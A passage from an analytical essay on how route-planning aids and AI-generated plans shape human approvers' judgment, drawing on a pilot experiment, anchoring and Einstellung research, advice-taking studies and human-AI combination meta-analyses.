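But the improved program still relies on a model, which now includes σ. The designers would have to estimate σ from past forecasts, most of them for ordinary weather. If the true value for volatile Texas thunderstorms were 30 miles, the route that the program had passed as a 5% risk would carry a risk of about 20%. Showing the approver a risk figure next to the route could also make the plan look more thoroughly checked than it was. Brittle cases would be rarer but probably harder to recognise.

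How much this matters depends on figures that the argument doesn't include. If better modelling makes failures very rare and the remaining ones are no worse than before, the aid is safer, even if the people approving its plans have become less alert. People might respond to the improvement by checking much less, which would undo some of the gain. The flight-planning experiments can't show whether they do, because all three versions of the testbed used the same model of the weather.

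### Tools that signal their own limits

A designer could also leave the model as it is and have the tool warn people when it faces a situation its model doesn't cover. Layton and colleagues propose something similar, an "intelligent alerting function" that would either warn the pilot that a route might come too close to a developing problem or stop the computer from suggesting such a route. They also caution that pilots may fixate on the routes that remain on the screen and fail to notice a better route the computer missed or a poor one the filter let through, a concern that applies particularly to the second version.

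If the alert uses the same model as the route search, it will miss the same hazards. If it uses a better model of how storms develop, the designers could put that model into the search and produce better routes directly. An alert makes most sense when it relies on a crude rule that is independent of the main model, such as a minimum distance from any severe storm. This rule would reject too many routes if it controlled the search, but it can be useful as a warning, and it would have flagged the Texas route without predicting how the storms would move.

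Crude rules cover only the hazards that somebody has thought of. For the rest, a tool would have to recognise that a situation is unlike those it was built for. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, a paper from 1996, explains why this was difficult for the expert systems of the time. Methods for checking whether a set of rules was complete already existed, but they were not much use in practice. Even thirty yes-or-no findings can be combined in 2³⁰ ways, more than a billion. Most of these combinations may never occur, so the experts who supply the rules never consider them, and their answers become rather speculative when they are asked about cases outside their experience. According to the paper, even systems that seem fairly complete are liable to make stupid errors.

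Novelty is also an imperfect sign of trouble, because a tool may handle an unusual situation well and leave out something critical in a familiar one, as in the Texas problem. Scattered summer thunderstorms are ordinary there, so a program that compared the map with past maps could easily have found nothing strange. The planning tool's mistake was to assume that the forecast would hold, and it made that assumption on every flight.

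When an aid has a good warning for poor plans, a plan that comes without a warning is more likely to be sound. Suppose that 2% of an aid's plans are poor, and that the warning goes off for 80% of the poor plans and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 plans, it goes off for 160 of the 200 poor plans and for 980 sound ones, so about six warnings in seven are false alarms. Of the 8,860 plans without a warning, 40 are poor, or about one in 220, compared with one in 50 among all plans.

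Approvers are clearly better off with such a tool if they investigate each warning and keep checking the other plans as they did before. But they have good reason to check the other plans less, since those are now much safer on average. If they do, the 40 poor plans among them get the least attention. Similarly, Billings suspected that the crews in the takeoff accidents had come to count on a warning that usually worked.

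The designers of these older systems could at least list what they had left out. The testbed's designers knew that it ignored uncertainty in the forecast, and they could have said so on the screen. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and now write plans for many AI agents, have no such list because nobody specified their model of the world item by item. Such a planner may still detect some of its own bad plans, perhaps more often than a rule-based system could. Its designers can find out whether it does only by testing it, and the tests will cover only the situations they thought to include.

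## The view that a plan seen first narrows the planner's thinking

The safety-valve argument depends on a proposal changing how the approver sees the problem, but how this happens is still an open question. Psychologists have several possible explanations, most of them older than planning software, and they point to different remedies. A second proposal might help if the first keeps the approver from noticing better plans, but it would not replace what approvers miss by not building the plan themselves.

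Two episodes from the pilot experiment may need different explanations. In the Portland problem, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took one that ran fairly close to the storm, and none of the 20 worked out a route on the other side of it. In the Texas problem, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one class of route, but four of the ten still took the poor eastern one.

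### A first number pulls the next one

Anchoring means that a first value or proposal pulls later judgments towards itself. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

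Their explanation was that people start from the given number and adjust, but stop adjusting too soon. A simple way to write this is

estimate = own + k × (anchor − own),

where "own" is the estimate the person would have given without the anchor and k is the strength of the pull. The two anchors were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, which makes k about 0.36. Professionals are susceptible too. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand of either 34 or 12 months for the same crime. The higher demand led to sentences almost eight months longer, about a third of the gap again, although a computer science student was playing the prosecutor.

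If a pilot planning alone would pass a storm at 60 miles and the computer's route passes it at 20 miles, then with k at 0.36 he would end up at about 46 miles after seeing that route. This fits the direction of the effect in the Portland problem, where pilots who saw the computer's route flew closer to the storm than most sketchers did, but not its size, because nine out of ten took the computer's route exactly instead of settling somewhere in between. A defender of anchoring could reply that the testbed allowed only fixed waypoints, so a moderate pull might move a pilot from one waypoint to the next. But that requires the pilot to have weighed the two waypoints, and most of these pilots never looked at them closely.

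Anchoring fits the Texas problem worse. Several pilots drew a route on the other side of the weather and then came back to the suggested eastern route. If they had adjusted too little from that route, they would have drawn a similar one a bit further from the storms. Tversky and Kahneman also describe adjustment from an anchor as a strategy that people usually use to predict numbers, and choosing between east and west is not a numerical prediction. Pilots did have to estimate for themselves how much distance from a storm was enough. A route that passes very near a storm might make a small margin look normal, but the pilots' published remarks don't show whether it did.

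People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there. The sketchers in the pilot study may have been anchored in a similar way, since the first few waypoints a pilot draws limit where he can sensibly go next.

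### Looking for reasons that the proposal is right

Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different account of the wheel-of-fortune result, called selective accessibility, in which the pull comes from memory. Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger (2000) describe its steps in *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias*. Someone who receives a value first tests whether it is the correct answer, and tends to look for confirmation. Facts that agree with the value then come to mind more easily, and the person uses them to form an estimate.

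*Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999) reports four supporting studies. Mussweiler and Strack later tested the memory step with car prices. According to *Overlap of accessible information and anchoring* (2016), people who had just compared the average price of a car with a high figure were quicker to recognise words associated with luxury cars.

If this account is right, thinking harder may not protect planners, because part of that thinking is collecting facts that fit the plan. Bodenhausen and colleagues used similar reasoning when they expected sad people, who tend to mull things over, to be more susceptible to anchors than other people.

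The Texas problem depended on facts that pilots had to remember because the screen didn't show them. The eastern route looks dangerous only to someone who recalls that Texas thunderstorms can grow and merge, and that forecasts of them are often wrong. If seeing a proposal makes recall one-sided, the harm should appear here, and Layton and colleagues report that pilots who saw the computer's suggestion reasoned less about the uncertainty of the forecast, or not at all. The Portland problem also fits this view. One pilot in the on-request group got his route, said he wanted to "check and make sure", and then looked at its fuel and arrival time, on which a short route with a tidy altitude profile was likely to do well.

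The evidence for one-sided recall in particular is thin. The researchers infer it from what the pilots didn't mention, and laboratory results published by Harris and colleagues in 2019 and Bahník in 2021 count against it. Some anchoring researchers now consider it refuted. People may still check a proposal mainly by looking for signs that it is right, whether or not their recall is one-sided.

One remedy is therefore to have people look for signs that the proposal is wrong. Mussweiler et al. (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, recommend considering the opposite. The sketchers who wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north did this without being told to.

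### A known solution hides a better one

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out water with imaginary jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives one of his problems, in which the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, Luchins set one that also had a shorter solution. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, for example, the usual method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Most people kept using the longer method. He then set a problem that only the short method could solve, and many of them said it had no solution. People who had not done the earlier problems solved it quickly. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after the German word for a mental set.

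Experts' thinking can narrow in the same way. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe asking strong chess players for the shortest win in a position that contained two. One was a five-move "smothered mate", a well-known pattern in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar and took three moves. All the players soon saw the five-move win and said they were looking for a shorter one. Half of the International Masters found the three-move win, compared with 18% of the Masters and none of the slightly weaker Candidate Masters. When the researchers moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, every player found the three-move win.

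The researchers also gave the altered position to weaker players, which let them estimate the size of the effect. International Masters did about as well when the familiar win was available as players three standard deviations weaker did when it was not. That gap is 600 rating points, and under the standard Elo formula the weaker player can expect to score about 3% of the available game points. The estimate is rough because some of the groups seem to have been small. Two of the success rates among the weaker players, 63% and 13%, look like five and one out of eight.

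In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded the eye movements of players trying to solve chess problems. The players believed they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares relevant to the one they had already found. Their first idea was directing their attention without their noticing.

A bad enough first idea does not have this effect. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices on positions with a tempting, familiar-looking move. In one position the tempting move was good but not the best, and eight experts and eight novices played it. In three other positions it was a blunder, and none of the experts played it. The nine experts who found the best move in the first position gradually stopped looking at the corner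 of the board where the tempting move was, while the eight who played the tempting move did not. The comparison is imperfect because there was only one position where the tempting move was good, and everybody saw it first. But it suggests that proposals that look sound are the most likely to block a better plan, and the eastern route over Texas looked sound on every check the testbed offered.

The first idea in these chess experiments came from the player's own knowledge, so applying them to a route that a computer displays requires a further assumption. Design research comes closer to that case. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith gave student designers problems such as a car-mounted bicycle rack or a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them pictures of an existing solution. Those designers tended to repeat features of the example, including features that contradicted the brief,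 even when instructed to avoid them. Later researchers have reproduced this "design fixation", though not for every kind of designer and example.

The results on the Portland problem fit the view that a first solution blocks others, since none of the 20 pilots with access to the route search developed a second class of route. The results on the Texas problem do not, because the pilot A9 drew the western route himself, whereas the chess players could not see the three-move win. At most, seeing the eastern route kept A9 from repairing the western one. But C8 had also seen the eastern route first, and he still found a way above the turbulence that made A9 give up.

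Some pilots in the automatic group may have adopted the program's standard along with its plan, much as the design students adopted a flawed feature. On every problem, the experimenter told this group that the computer had based its suggestion on constraints of no turbulence and no precipitation. Several of these pilots then rejected the western route because of turbulence. This explanation is speculation, because the testbed's flight log displayed turbulence by default to all thirty pilots, and sketchers checked it too.

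### Stopping early and rejecting on one criterion

A person can also end up with a poor plan by trying to save effort. The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for stopping the search once an option is good enough. The crews in the simulator studies who considered only one route were satisficing without any aid.

Suppose that a planner has a plan on the screen that looks worth x, and that working out another one, of uncertain worth V, costs c in time and effort. Looking further pays only if

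E[max(V − x, 0)] > c,

which means that the average gain from another plan, counting a worse plan as no gain, must exceed the cost. If a pilot thinks another route would burn anywhere from 600 pounds more fuel to 200 pounds less, with all values equally likely, he has a one-in-four chance of saving an average of 100 pounds. The expected saving is 25 pounds, hardly worth several minutes of sketching in a busy cockpit.

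A proposal therefore shortens the search even if it doesn't bias the person at all. The pilot would otherwise have to start drawing, but now he only has to decide whether to go on, and the better the proposal looks, the less reason he has to do so. However, x stands for how good the plan looks, and a plan can look better than it is when the tool leaves something out of its model. The approver then stops too early, for a reason that would have been sensible if the plan were sound.

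This view fits the Portland problem well. A9 compared the suggestion with the original route, looked at the radar and turbulence, and decided to "stick with" the suggestion. The simple form of the view doesn't fit the Texas problem. A pilot who stops at the first acceptable plan would have taken the eastern route at once or kept looking until he found something better. Several pilots in the automatic group instead looked further, rejected what they found, and returned to the eastern route.

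Elimination by aspects, the strategy that S6 followed leg by leg, explains the rejection. In Tversky's full theory, people pick each criterion with a probability that depends on its importance. Suppose that only two things distinguish the routes over Texas: the eastern one has smooth air, and the western one keeps its distance from the storms. If a pilot gives these the weights s and d, he picks the eastern route with probability

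s ÷ (s + d).

A pilot who cares three times as much about distance from the storms as about smooth air goes east one time in four, but the weights apply only to criteria he has in mind. If nothing prompts him to think about how the storms might develop, d is effectively zero and he goes east every time, even though he would say, if asked, that distance from the storms matters more. A9's change of mind in the debriefing fits this.

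The rule discards good options for small faults. The computer recommended the shortest route that met the limits. With looser limits, it chose the western route, although the eastern route had no turbulence or precipitation and would also have met them. The western route was therefore at least as short as the eastern one, and Layton and colleagues judged it clearly more reasonable. Pilots who rejected the western route because of rough air over its last third also gave up its other substantial advantages.

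Pilots using all three versions of the testbed sometimes rejected routes on a single criterion, so the computer's suggestion did not create the habit, but it did change what happened next. A pilot in the sketching group who rejected a route had to draw another, which could go almost anywhere. A pilot in the automatic group who rejected his own western route still had the computer's eastern route on the screen, and could accept it because it was the one left, without having compared the two.

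### What a planner learns by building the plan

All these explanations concern how people use the information they have. In the Portland problem, the sketchers also had information from the enlarged map around Dupree that most of the others lacked. They opened that map while drawing their routes, and a pilot who accepts a finished route has no reason to open it.

On this account, the other pilots may not have reasoned badly. They concluded that the route cleared the storm because it did so on a map of the whole country. The purpose of looking also matters. The sketchers zoomed in with a choice to make, and a pilot who opened the same enlarged view only to look at a finished route might not have asked what would happen if the storm moved.

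Deciding roughly what to do before seeing the computer's route did not replace this step. C3, in the on-request group, looked at the radar and said, "what I want to do is come to the north." He then asked the computer for a route, got a northern one, said it was about what he had in mind, and took it. He had chosen the general direction himself, but the risk lay in the choice of a particular leg, which the computer had made for him.

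Building a plan can also mislead. In the Texas problem, the sketcher S6 had zoomed in around Denver on the forecast map when he decided to turn east. The kind of close-up view that alerted pilots over South Dakota drew his attention to a local difficulty and away from the whole route. People who build plans leg by leg learn more about each leg, but may never check whether the whole plan is heading the right way. S6 and at least one other pilot also planned the start of this flight from the forecast map, apparently without realising which map was on the screen.

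### Is over-reliance an explanation?

People who study automation often describe this narrowing more simply, as automation bias or complacency. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s for using a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing other information. It can lead someone to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Complacency means checking a usually reliable system less often than one should. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

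If the computer's route had replaced the pilots' own search, as automation bias in this sense implies, those who received it automatically should have looked at less information. In the Portland problem they did in one respect, as only half of them displayed the airways. In the Texas problem they looked at about as much as the sketchers. All ten opened the radar map, eight looked at the fronts and five at the winds, compared with ten, ten and five of the sketchers, and they worked out more kinds of route. The on-request group looked at the least information, with one pilot in ten opening the wind display and three exploring more than one class of route. Layton and colleagues call this only a trend. If any pilots were relying on the computer instead of searching themselves, they were probably the ones who chose to ask it for a route.

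Layton and colleagues conclude that blind acceptance can't explain the poor choices over Texas, because the pilots clearly generated and evaluated alternatives. The two problems show why they call "overreliance" a shallow label. The word would cover both the Portland pilots, who never saw the awkward leg, and the Texas pilots, who saw an alternative and rejected it for the wrong reason. A designer who accepts the word as an explanation may try to make users more suspicious or give them more to do. But an enlarged map might have been enough for the Portland pilots, and a display that compared whole routes might have worked better for the Texas pilots.

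Their alternative also has a weakness, because explanations this specific are easy to produce once the results are in. The prediction that Layton and colleagues got right in advance, about the poor Texas route, was general, like those the word "overreliance" supports. Their best example of a detailed explanation, the enlarged map, came afterwards. For the Texas problem they have a careful account of several pilots' reasoning, but the difference between the groups, four pilots against one, is small enough to be chance. Their account of how the suggestion led these pilots astray could be accurate about each of them even if the suggestion made no difference across many pilots.

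Labels such as automation bias are also useful because comparing error rates across cockpits, hospitals and offices requires a category that applies to all of them, which detailed accounts can't provide. Layton and colleagues themselves use "Overreliance" as a heading for their conclusions about the pilots who accepted the poor route. Their objection applies to anyone who treats the word as a diagnosis, and it is strongest for the Texas problem, where the pilots' behaviour was least like blind trust. It is weaker for the Portland problem, where the pilots accepted a finished route after a few checks and did not look into the alternatives. "They let the computer do the searching" is a fair description of that behaviour, and the example of the enlarged map shows why it mattered.

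### How to tell the explanations apart

The think-aloud records can't show which mechanism was at work, partly because people don't always know what they are attending to. The chess players sincerely reported that they were searching for alternatives while they kept looking at the first solution. Similarly, a pilot's sketch of a western route doesn't show how much attention he gave the route after drawing it.

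An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one feature at a time. Researchers would need several problems like the Texas one, in which the computer's route looks sound and isn't, and a group that plans without any proposal for comparison. They could then vary three things among the pilots who see the poor route:

- where the pilots believe it came from, a planning aid or a program that picks airways at random
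- whether an enlarged map of the riskiest leg opens together with the route
- whether the better route has a conspicuous flaw, such as the turbulence over Texas.

The table gives the result to expect under each explanation, in terms of how many pilots choose the poor route.

| Explanation | Pilots think the route is random | Enlarged map opens with the route | Better route has no conspicuous flaw |
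|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | little change | little change | little change |
| First solution blocks others | little change | little change | little change, since few pilots find the better route |
| Stopping at the first acceptable plan | little change | fewer, if the map reveals the risk | little change |
| Rejecting on one criterion | little change | little change | many fewer |
| Information lost by not building the plan | little change | many fewer | little change |
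| Automation bias | many fewer | little change | little change |

Two rows are almost the same, but eye tracking could tell them apart. If the first solution blocks others, pilots who say they are looking for another route will keep looking at the area around the computer's route. If anchoring is the cause, they will look elsewhere but draw routes that lean towards the computer's. To test for one-sided recall, the researchers could ask some pilots, before they decide, to name a reason the computer's route might fail, and see whether they accept it less often than the other pilots do.

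The results would probably be less tidy than the table, since several of these mechanisms can operate in one person within a few minutes. A pilot might stop searching early on an easy problem and reject a route on a single criterion on a hard one. A9 seems to have done this. He accepted the first adequate route around the Portland storm, and three problems into the session he rejected a better route over Texas because of its turbulence.

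The experiment would also be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of pilots who take the poor route, researchers would need about 80 pilots in each group, or 160 in all, over five times as many as in the original study. Giving each pilot several brittle problems would reduce the number, but a pilot who sees one bad suggestion after another will soon stop trusting the computer, so the researchers would have to scatter the poor routes among many sound ones. With one poor route in ten, a pilot would have to solve forty problems to provide four useful answers. The thirty pilots in the original study each took about an hour and a half to solve four problems.

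## The view that following a usually good aid is reasonable

A pilot who stops trusting a computer after several bad routes is responding sensibly to its record, and so is a pilot who trusts a computer that has nearly always been right. On this view, accepting plans without fully checking them is a policy, and even a good policy will sometimes produce a bad result. The pilots who took the eastern route over Texas chose poorly on that flight, but they may have been following a rule that would serve them well over a career.

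The automatic group had already seen two sound suggestions, which gave them only modest grounds for the rule. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a future success rate from past successes, puts the chance that the next suggestion is also sound at (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 75%. After 100 sound suggestions in a row, the estimate is 99%, and a dispatcher who uses the same software every day could build up such a record.

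### What a check is worth

Checking a route fully means repeating much of the planning. That took the pilots in the experiment over twenty minutes per problem, and they were not flying an aircraft at the same time.

A check is worth making if

q × r × C > k,

where q is the share of the aid's plans that are poor, r is the share of those that the approver would otherwise accept and the check would stop, C is the average cost of carrying out a poor plan, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose that one plan in a hundred is poor, that a check would stop half of the poor ones, and that a poor plan costs $25,000 on average. The check is then worth $125 per plan. If the software improves until only one plan in a thousand is poor, the same check is worth $12.50, and it may no longer be worth the time.

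So an approver who checks less as an aid gets better isn't necessarily complacent. Calling them complacent requires a standard for how much checking is right. The inequality provides one, although an approver seldom knows any of its four numbers. It also makes quick checks easier to justify than thorough ones. Measuring how close a route passes to the nearest severe storm takes seconds, so it can be worth doing even when poor plans are very rare.

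### People often make too little use of advice

Psychologists have mostly found that people trust advice too little. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth, and found that people discounted advice relative to their own opinions. In *Receiving other people's advice*, Yaniv (2004) inferred the weights by comparing people's initial opinions and the advice they received with their final judgments. According to *Seeking advice*, an article on how people sample advice, the underweighting of advice is the most consistent finding in the field. Averaging one's own estimate with the adviser's usually works best, but people do it only some of the time.

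The weight of advice appears in the same kind of equation as the pull of an anchor:

final = own + w × (advice − own).

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, any weight above zero was an error, because a wheel of fortune knows nothing about the United Nations. An adviser usually knows something. If the person's errors and the adviser's are independent and neither leans consistently one way, the best weight is

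w = s² ÷ (s² + t²),

where s is the typical size of the person's errors and t is that of the adviser's. Two equally good judges should get equal weight. If the adviser's errors are half as large, the advice should get a weight of 0.8. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, makes the related point that someone who gives an expert's advice equal weight is still discounting it.

Giving a good adviser too little weight leads to much larger errors. If the adviser's errors are half the size of the person's, and the person's average squared error when working alone is 1, the best weighting of the two reduces it to 0.20. Someone who accepts the advice outright gets 0.25, which is nearly as good. Someone who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 gets 0.51, about twice as much.

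One explanation is that people use advice less well when they have already formed their own opinion. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, had people estimate the calories in various foods using other people's estimates. Participants who could not form their own estimates first were more accurate than those who could. If this carried over to flight planning, seeing the computer's route before forming a plan would be an advantage.

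The case for averaging a person's estimate with an aid's may not apply to plans. People can average two calorie estimates, but the average of a northern route and a southern one may go through the storm. A pilot who is unsure between them has to choose one, so a small shift in trust can change the whole plan. The equation for combining estimates also assumes independent errors, and a brittle aid may err in the same cases as the person.

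The underweighting of advice seen in experiments may also be sensible outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of the same thesis, accepts that participants would earn more by taking more advice. But they bring habits from a world in which trusting too readily can do serious harm, because an adviser may be careless or want something from them.

Results on advice from computers are mixed. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often chose human forecasts, even when the algorithm was more accurate. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported that lay people gave advice more weight if they thought an algorithm had produced it. The difference may partly depend on whether people have seen the algorithm fail. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form opinions of advisers quickly, and that a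 good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

### A break-even point for the flight-planning aid

An aid that improves most plans and spoils a few can be worth having, depending on how common the bad cases are and how much harm they do. The pilot experiment gives a rough example. In the Oakland problem, the computer's suggestion removed a 40% chance of an inefficient route, but over Texas it raised the chance of a poor one by 30 percentage points.

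Let q now be the share of problems that are brittle cases, c the cost of an inefficient route and C the average cost of a poor one. The aid saves 0.4c in each ordinary case and loses 0.3C in each brittle one, so it pays if

(1 − q) × 0.4c > q × 0.3C,

which is the same as

q ÷ (1 − q) < (0.4 ÷ 0.3) × (c ÷ C).

| Cost of a poor route compared with an inefficient one | The aid pays if brittle cases make up less than |
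|---|---|
| the same | 57% |
| 10 times | 12% |
| 50 times | 2.6% |
| 200 times | 0.7% |
| 1,000 times | 0.13% |

The answer depends mostly on the cost ratio, which nobody can observe. Suppose the slower route costs an airline $500 in fuel and delay. At a ratio of 50, a poor route would cost $25,000 on average, which is the expected cost of a one-in-4,000 chance of a $100 million accident. If the chance were one in 200, the ratio would be 1,000, and the aid would lose its advantage once more than about one in 750 cases were brittle.

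The 40% and the 30 points come from groups of ten pilots and are only illustrative. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from about 4 to 69 percentage points. For the harm it runs from about −8 to 60, so the suggestion may have done no harm, in which case the aid is worth using however common brittle cases are. At the unfavourable end of both intervals, the 2.6% in the table falls to 0.13%. Combining two extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, but the estimate is still too imprecise to rely on.

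The threshold also depends on the choice of cases. Every route in the Portland problem was acceptable, so the aid had little to improve there. If half of all ordinary problems were like that one, the benefit would be 20 points and the threshold 1.3%. The pilots who had to ask for a suggestion gained 30 points in the Oakland problem and lost 20 in the Texas problem, so their threshold is 2.9%, about the same as for the pilots who received one automatically.

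The calculation should also include people's own errors. In Layton and colleagues' study, a planner sketching his own route went all the way around the Texas storms and used 24% more fuel, roughly eight times the extra fuel used on the southern route from Oakland. If the suggestion prevents detours like his, the threshold rises only from 2.6% to 2.7%, because the assumed harm from a poor route far outweighs everything else in the calculation.

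### Does more automation help on balance?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe their group's 2014 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 18 studies comparing higher and lower degrees of automation. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it takes over more stages of a task, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the data, or does more of the work within a stage. The group found that people with more automation performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

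They measured the relationship with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. The degree of automation had a correlation of +0.51 with routine performance across 16 studies and −0.34 with performance after a breakdown across nine. The trade-off looked sharpest in six studies that compared aids that only analyse information with aids that also select an action, which is roughly the difference between sketching a route and receiving one. In those studies, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but only two of the six measured the latter.

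These results can't be used directly in the break-even calculation. Many of the original papers didn't report effect sizes, so the researchers ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant. The correlations therefore show the direction of changes in performance but not their size. Also, "breakdown" meant that the automation stopped and people had to take over the task by hand. Those people knew that something was wrong, whereas pilots looking at the eastern route over Texas had no such signal.

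The participants in 14 of the 18 studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with help from a computerised system at one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did no worse, and on one measure they understood the situation better.

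Wickens and colleagues object that the aid kept working when the valve failed. A working aid may well help people deal with a fault elsewhere in the plant. The experiment also had only eight crews per condition and did not measure routine performance, and the operators' ratings suggested that higher automation left them more out of the loop. These are fair objections to the claim that the trade-off disappears in complex work. But for someone deciding whether to rely on an aid, the experiment is still useful evidence that automation can help experts in a difficult situation if the aid handles that situation correctly.

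Jamieson and Skraaning also raise a broader doubt in a reply to the human factors researcher David Kaber. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can reliably deduce how people will perform in complex systems from data on simple ones. If they are right, neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic half of the lumberjack effect can be safely generalized from students in a laboratory to pilots in a cockpit. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they consider the question open.

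### People working with AI

More recent evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, enough for the average person with AI to outperform about 74% of people working without it.

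On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better alone, while adding the AI raised it by 0.46 when the person was better alone. In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as an approver does.

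Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They point to an experiment in which participants saw an AI's prediction before judging whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Participants would have scored higher by accepting every prediction, because they overruled more correct predictions than wrong ones. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made.

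Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) reviewed 44 articles on experts using AI decision support and likewise found the best results when the person and the AI performed at similar, high levels. That is a reason to doubt that a strong system overseen by a much weaker human judge will do better than the system alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds to Vaccaro and colleagues by calling for experiments on how people learn while they work with AI. Unlike bird experts, who already know birds, planners may learn slowly when to overrule the software, because a planner who takes the computer's route never finds out how the other route would have gone.

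These results support deferring to a better system, but with large qualifications. The experiments differed enormously, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation. The AI systems tested are now old. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people picked from a fixed set of options, which resembles approving a plan more than making one. In the roughly 10% that involved creating something, such as text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could be chance. Most importantly, the standard measures give equal weight to mistakes of the same kind. Confusing two similar birds counts as much as any other error, but errors in flight planning vary enormously in how much harm they do.

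### How rare disasters stay hidden

An aid can perform well on average and still be too dangerous to use, because disasters are too rare to appear in the average. Suppose one poor route in a thousand ends in an accident. A pilot who accepts a poor route will almost always land safely and may count it as a success for the software. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers lose their reputation quickly after mistakes, but this would protect the pilot only if he could see them.

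Even with perfect information, it takes a long record to show that brittle cases are rare. If an aid has produced no poor plans in n problems, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 ÷ n of its plans are poor. An airline would need sound plans on about 115 problems in a row to establish that the share is below 2.6%, and on about 2,250 to establish that it is below 0.13%. Those problems would also have to resemble future ones, because a clean winter record is weak evidence of how the aid will handle thunderstorms in July.

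Rare failures may also happen together. A simplification in shared software affects every flight that meets the same conditions, whereas a pilot's bad habit affects only his own flights. On a bad afternoon in Texas, one program could send a dozen aircraft towards the same closing gap. An airline or a regulator has good reason to fear that afternoon more than the same errors spread over a year, even if the average harm per flight is no higher.

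### Whether the person can tell the cases apart

Critics also argue that relying on an aid is reasonable only if the person can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Taken literally, this is too strong, because someone who can't tell good proposals from bad ones has to treat them all alike, and accepting them all may be their best policy. The participants who judged hotel reviews were in roughly that position.

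The argument is stronger when something on the screen separates the cases. Suppose that 1% of problems are brittle, and that the proposed route passes between two severe storms in 80% of those but in only 5% of the ordinary ones. By Bayes' rule, when a pilot sees a route like that, the chance that he is facing a brittle case is

(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05),

or about 14%. When the route doesn't pass between severe storms, the chance is about 0.2%. If a poor route costs 50 times as much as an inefficient one, the same pilot should accept the second kind of route and plan for himself when he gets the first. A good overall record justifies trusting an aid by default, but it doesn't justify ignoring a warning sign on the map.

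The pilots over Texas could see that sign, the gap between the storms, since all ten in the automatic group opened the radar display. Whether their reliance was reasonable depends on whether the suggestion made them less likely to recognise it. If seeing a plan first leads approvers to look mainly for signs that it is right, they may notice the gap in far fewer than 80% of brittle cases. If they notice it no more often in brittle cases than in ordinary ones, it doesn't help them tell the two apart, and they have to treat every proposal alike.

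An approver in that position may do nothing wrong by accepting every plan, as long as brittle cases are rare enough. But his approval doesn't remove any poor plans, and an airline that counts it as a check on the software will overestimate how safe its flights are.

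## Does it matter whether the person or the machine plans first?

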